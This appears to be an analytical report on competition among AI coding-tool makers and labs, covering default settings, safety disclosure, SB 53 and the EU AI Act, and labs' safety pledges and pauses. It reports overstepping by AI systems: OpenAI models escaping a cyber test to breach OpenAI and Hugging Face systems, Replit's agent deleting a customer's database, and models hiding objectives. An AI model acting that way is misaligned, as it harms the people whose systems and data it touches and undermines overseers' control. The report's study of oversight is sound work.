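Other toolmakers use privacy to distinguish themselves. Zed, which makes a competing editor, promises in its terms that neither it nor its AI providers will train on customers' data unless the customer opts in. JetBrains turns data sharing off by default for paid licences and on for its free non-commercial licence. Its free users in effect exchange their data for the software, whereas GitHub's new default also covers individuals who pay for Pro.

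GitHub and OpenAI give company plans the more private default. This fits the earlier prediction that protections appear first for informed buyers, who have lawyers to read the terms and spend enough to bargain.

### Who can see a new project

A local coding agent edits files on the user's own computer, so a new project stays private until someone uploads it. App builders host the project from the start, so their visibility settings matter more. Lovable's free plan and Grok's publishing screen both favoured public access in the incidents described earlier. The company behind an app builder may like public projects because they advertise its product, and a paid privacy setting gives free users a reason to upgrade.

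Coding agents can still expose a project by uploading it to the wrong place. Claude Code's classifier now checks whether the destination is public and, if it is, blocks uploads of private code.

Cursor turned on a hosting service, Origin, by default for paid plans in August 2026, three days after SpaceX finished buying the company. Origin shows customers' GitHub projects alongside new ones and copies GitHub's rules about who can read them. Constantin (2026) reported at the time, in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, that Cursor had published no terms explaining what it could do with the stored data.

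### Defaults that choose a supplier

With Origin, Cursor also offers its customers a service they already get from GitHub. They can try it without leaving GitHub, since changes to existing projects still go there. If they later start new projects in Origin, GitHub loses that business without any customer deciding to cancel.

Databases, hosts and code libraries can gain or lose customers in the same way. A gym owner who asks for a booking site probably won't name a database, so the agent or builder picks one. About a fifth of the Lovable projects that Crissy Field found used Supabase, and many of their owners had probably never compared it with alternatives. Supabase spends little to win such customers, but Lovable controls the default, and new Lovable customers no longer need an account with an outside host because Lovable has a built-in database.

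Security settings can also favour some suppliers. The sites that Cursor lets sandboxed commands reach by default include storage run by Vercel and Cloudflare, but not Supabase or Netlify. A command that contacts Supabase or Netlify needs wider access. Cursor chose most of these sites for downloading common programming tools, so this is a small obstacle and may be unintended. Claude Code's classifier blocks an agent from deploying a site to production unless the user has authorised it. The user therefore has a say before the site goes live, but the agent may already have written the code to suit a particular host.

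The automatic reviewers also create business for model providers. Cursor's reviewer uses Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, with Anthropic's Haiku as the fallback, so an important safety feature depends on two of Cursor's competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models. In August, Anthropic stopped charging its individual and Team subscribers for the reviewer's tokens. An independent toolmaker could match that only by paying a model provider for the tokens itself.

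### Did competition change the defaults?

Three rivals introduced automatic reviewers within about ten weeks of each other, and two had made them the default by mid-August. Competitive pressure could explain this pattern, but so could several other causes.

Even a company with no rivals would have wanted to replace permission prompts that people had stopped reading. Anthropic and OpenAI also use these agents for their own work, so their staff had good reason to ask for fewer interruptions. Model providers that charge for usage also have a financial reason, because an agent waiting for approval uses no tokens. A toolmaker that charges a flat fee gains less from reducing interruptions.

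Better models made it practical to leave an agent alone for hours, but companies still chose the settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a company can decide how often an agent consults its user regardless of how capable the agent is. OpenAI, for example, had an automated reviewer ready for Codex in April but still had people review requests by default in September, after both rivals had changed their defaults. OpenAI may have felt less pressure to follow them because Codex's sandbox already prevented most permission prompts.

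Companies diverged on whether to train on users' data by default. Anthropic and GitHub began training on individual users' data unless they opted out, while Zed promised the opposite in its contract. GitHub justified its change partly by citing "established industry practices", the clearest sign that one company's default influenced another's. Few customers would choose a coding tool because it trains on their code, so competition for customers alone doesn't explain the change. Competition to build better models explains it more easily, since Anthropic and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, both train models that can learn from the data.

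## Safety testing and disclosure by labs and application companies

Customers can look up a coding tool's default settings, but to learn how it was tested they have to rely on what its maker publishes. Model providers publish much more about safety than the companies that build on their models.

### What the two kinds of company publish

Major models usually come with a system card, a document in which the provider describes its tests and safeguards. Capability tests measure the model's dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. Misuse tests measure how easily people can get the model to use those skills for harm. Providers also publish safety policies that set out which test results call for stronger safeguards.

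OpenAI's safety policy is the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That made Astra the first OpenAI model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards before release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from the company's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic sends some of these reports to outside reviewers, who see almost everything it removes from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism. Anthropic still chooses them, with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

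| | Model providers | Application companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Dangerous skills as well as coding | Mostly coding, as in CursorBench |
| Misuse tests | Results in system cards | Often left to the model's provider |
| Outside evaluation | Safety tests and reviews of risk reports | Security audits, such as SOC 2, and Lovable's AIUC-1 certificate |
| Incident reports | Some detailed accounts of their own failures | Mostly replies to flaws that outsiders found |

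The most serious recent incident report, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes how the company's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test that it had run with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI could hardly have kept a breach of another company's systems secret, so the report is only modest evidence of openness.

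Application companies' documents mostly cover topics other than model safety. Neither Cursor's technical report on Composer 2 nor a SOC 2 audit establishes whether Composer would help someone write malware.

A toolmaker's own safety testing matters less when its tool runs Claude or GPT, because the provider has already tested the model. It matters more for Composer and Cognition's SWE models, because retraining can undo earlier safety work. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests. Training on harmless data also weakened that resistance, but to a lesser extent. Tests of an open-weight model therefore can't establish the safety of a product made by retraining it.

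### An audit of 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of safety disclosure. From 95 candidates, the researchers kept 30 agents that could act with little supervision, were publicly available and could do general-purpose work. Each also had to be popular or come from an important developer, for example one worth at least $1 billion. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent as it stood at the end of 2025.

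Eight of the 45 concerned safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries, or 56 percent. The gaps were largest among enterprise agents, most of which run on other companies' models.

| Type of agent | Number | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and general coding agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
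| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. Only three agents had documented testing by outsiders, and all three came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries.

At the low end, the agents from Manus and Moonshot had information for only one entry each. Moonshot also makes Kimi K2.5, the model Composer 2 is built on. The index covers Moonshot's agent rather than the model, but the result suggests that toolmakers can't count on their model suppliers to have published the tests that the toolmakers leave out.

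Safety tests of the model alone are not enough, because an agent's tools and permissions also affect what it can do, as when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database. Leon Staufer, who led the research, makes this point in University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, and adds that many developers focus on the underlying model while disclosing little about the agent. Only four agents in the index had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere the paper counts two.)

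The index measures disclosure rather than safety. The researchers ran no tests of their own, so an agent with little documentation may be well protected. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies replied with substantive comments.

The index also leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, so it doesn't directly compare Claude Code with most of its independent rivals. The closest available evidence is on enterprise agents, whose makers also buy models and sell to companies. If makers of coding tools follow the same pattern, they will have certificates to show purchasing departments but will have published few safety results.

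### Who the law covers when a toolmaker retrains a model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later retraining. These companies must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments.

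Under SB 53, a company's revenue matters only if the company meets the computing threshold. Lovable could earn $1 billion a year from applications built with Claude and still have no duties under the law.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of a new model if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. It then has to document its changes, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If the original training and the retraining together exceed 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also test the model for serious dangers, secure it and report serious incidents.

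Composer 2.5 is a good test case because Cursor heavily retrained Kimi K2.5 to build it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per token for each parameter in use. K2.5 uses about 32 billion parameters at a time and learned from roughly 30 trillion tokens, including those used to train its predecessor, K2. Cursor's training made up 85 percent of the computing budget, assumed here to include Moonshot's original work.

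| | Calculations |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's training of Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cursor's additional training | 32.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 38.4 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10 × 10²⁴ |
| SB 53 threshold | 100 × 10²⁴ |

On these figures, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot, far more than the one-third that makes a company a provider in the EU. That conclusion depends only on the 85 percent figure. The total is also high enough for the EU's systemic-risk rules, even if the estimate is three times too high. But it is well below California's threshold, so the same model could require extensive safety testing in Europe and no report under SB 53.

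Neither law would treat a smaller company as the developer of a new model if it retrained K2.5 to write code in the company's preferred style, using 1 percent of the original computing. Yet Qi and colleagues' experiment shows that far less retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. Both laws use the amount of computing to estimate danger, which works better for a new model's abilities than for safeguards that retraining has removed.

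OpenAI wants governments to go further and require security measures from developers, firms that host models, and companies that sell applications to end users, which would include Lovable and Replit. Rules aimed only at application companies can backfire, and the proposal avoids that problem by covering all three groups. It could also benefit OpenAI, since a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small toolmaker.

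### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Three of the leading model providers have safety policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

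Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development. Its first policy, from 2023, had committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

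The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise because of competition it expected. This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects safety commitments, but it doesn't show that Anthropic spends less on safety. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

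Anthropic replaced the pledge with three narrower commitments:

- If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
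- If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on the progress it expected. The first two commitments may therefore already matter. But neither commitment seems likely to force a delay soon, because Anthropic would struggle to show that OpenAI is far behind, and it would need detailed knowledge of every serious rival's safeguards to meet the second condition.

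Smaller revisions are harder to interpret. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question didn't depend on such theft. That may be true, but the timing suggests that the release date mattered too. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews. Three months later, it stopped promising to share complete Risk Reports with all regular staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information was so sensitive.

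### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down

Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company won't slow its models' progress unless the rest of the industry does too. In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that fails. This is his wording, not the prospectus's, but it is consistent with the company's safety policy.

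Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company selling shares has a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong, so these warnings are poor evidence of how Anthropic weighs safety against speed.

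Shareholders alone probably couldn't force Anthropic to put profit first. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The company's leaders can therefore accept a costly delay, but customers could still move to OpenAI in the meantime.

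Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial pressure can cause a "race to the bottom", but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also raise standards. When people choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

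Competition for researchers could well have this effect, since they understand safety work better than most customers do. But the account comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and it doesn't show how often rivals actually changed their practices. He had already concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was not enough and that developers must also slow down. He wants the law to require this of every company, which would remove the disadvantage a company faces if it slows down alone.

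### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI did slow down on its own in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also announced that day that it was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*

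OpenAI took a broader pause after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this pause hurt it competitively.

OpenAI then made some of its precautions permanent. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to present a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning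 run.

The new monitoring may reduce OpenAI's research output more than the pauses did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20 percent. If that applied to all of OpenAI's research computing, the same machines would do a sixth less research, equivalent to losing two months a year. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and the August one covered only some of the training. The loss from monitoring is smaller if OpenAI monitors only its riskiest work.

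These decisions are good evidence that a model provider in close competition will sometimes accept delays for safety, but weaker evidence that it will do so before something goes wrong, because both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI also had commercial and legal reasons to act, since its models had just broken into someone else's systems. It could keep selling its existing models while training stopped, so a short pause in research cost it much less than withdrawing a product would have.

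### Safety limits on what toolmakers can sell

Restrictions on the strongest models also affect application companies directly. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the less restricted form, which is available only to organisations approved through separate programmes for security teams and life-science researchers. Both forms start at the same price.

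Restrictions on models' cyber capabilities will rarely affect most toolmakers, since building a login page doesn't require any restricted skills, but they matter to companies that want to sell security. Suppose Lovable wanted an agent to attack every new application before publication, to check that strangers can't read the database. The agent's requests would look much like a criminal's. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the earlier Fable 5 blocked such "dual-use" requests, which can serve either attack or defence. Lovable would probably need Anthropic's approval to offer the service with Claude, even with a cheaper model, because security teams also have to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

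Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2. An independent company that wants to use the model must get approval from Anthropic, its competitor. The restriction has a good safety reason, and Anthropic can supervise its own product more closely than someone else's, but the effect on competition is much the same whatever the motive. A toolmaker without approval could use an open-weight model, though it may be weaker and customers would lose the provider's monitoring.

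First-party tools are still subject to some limits. Safeguards that Anthropic builds into Fable 5.2 should apply in Claude Code as well as in an independent harness. Anthropic also once suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a notice on its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* page.

Astra gave OpenAI's own tool, Codex, a clearer advantage, because until the December agreement Codex could offer it and Cursor's own service could not. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, it said it usually relies on custom contracts with large partners to make sure their products are safe at scale.
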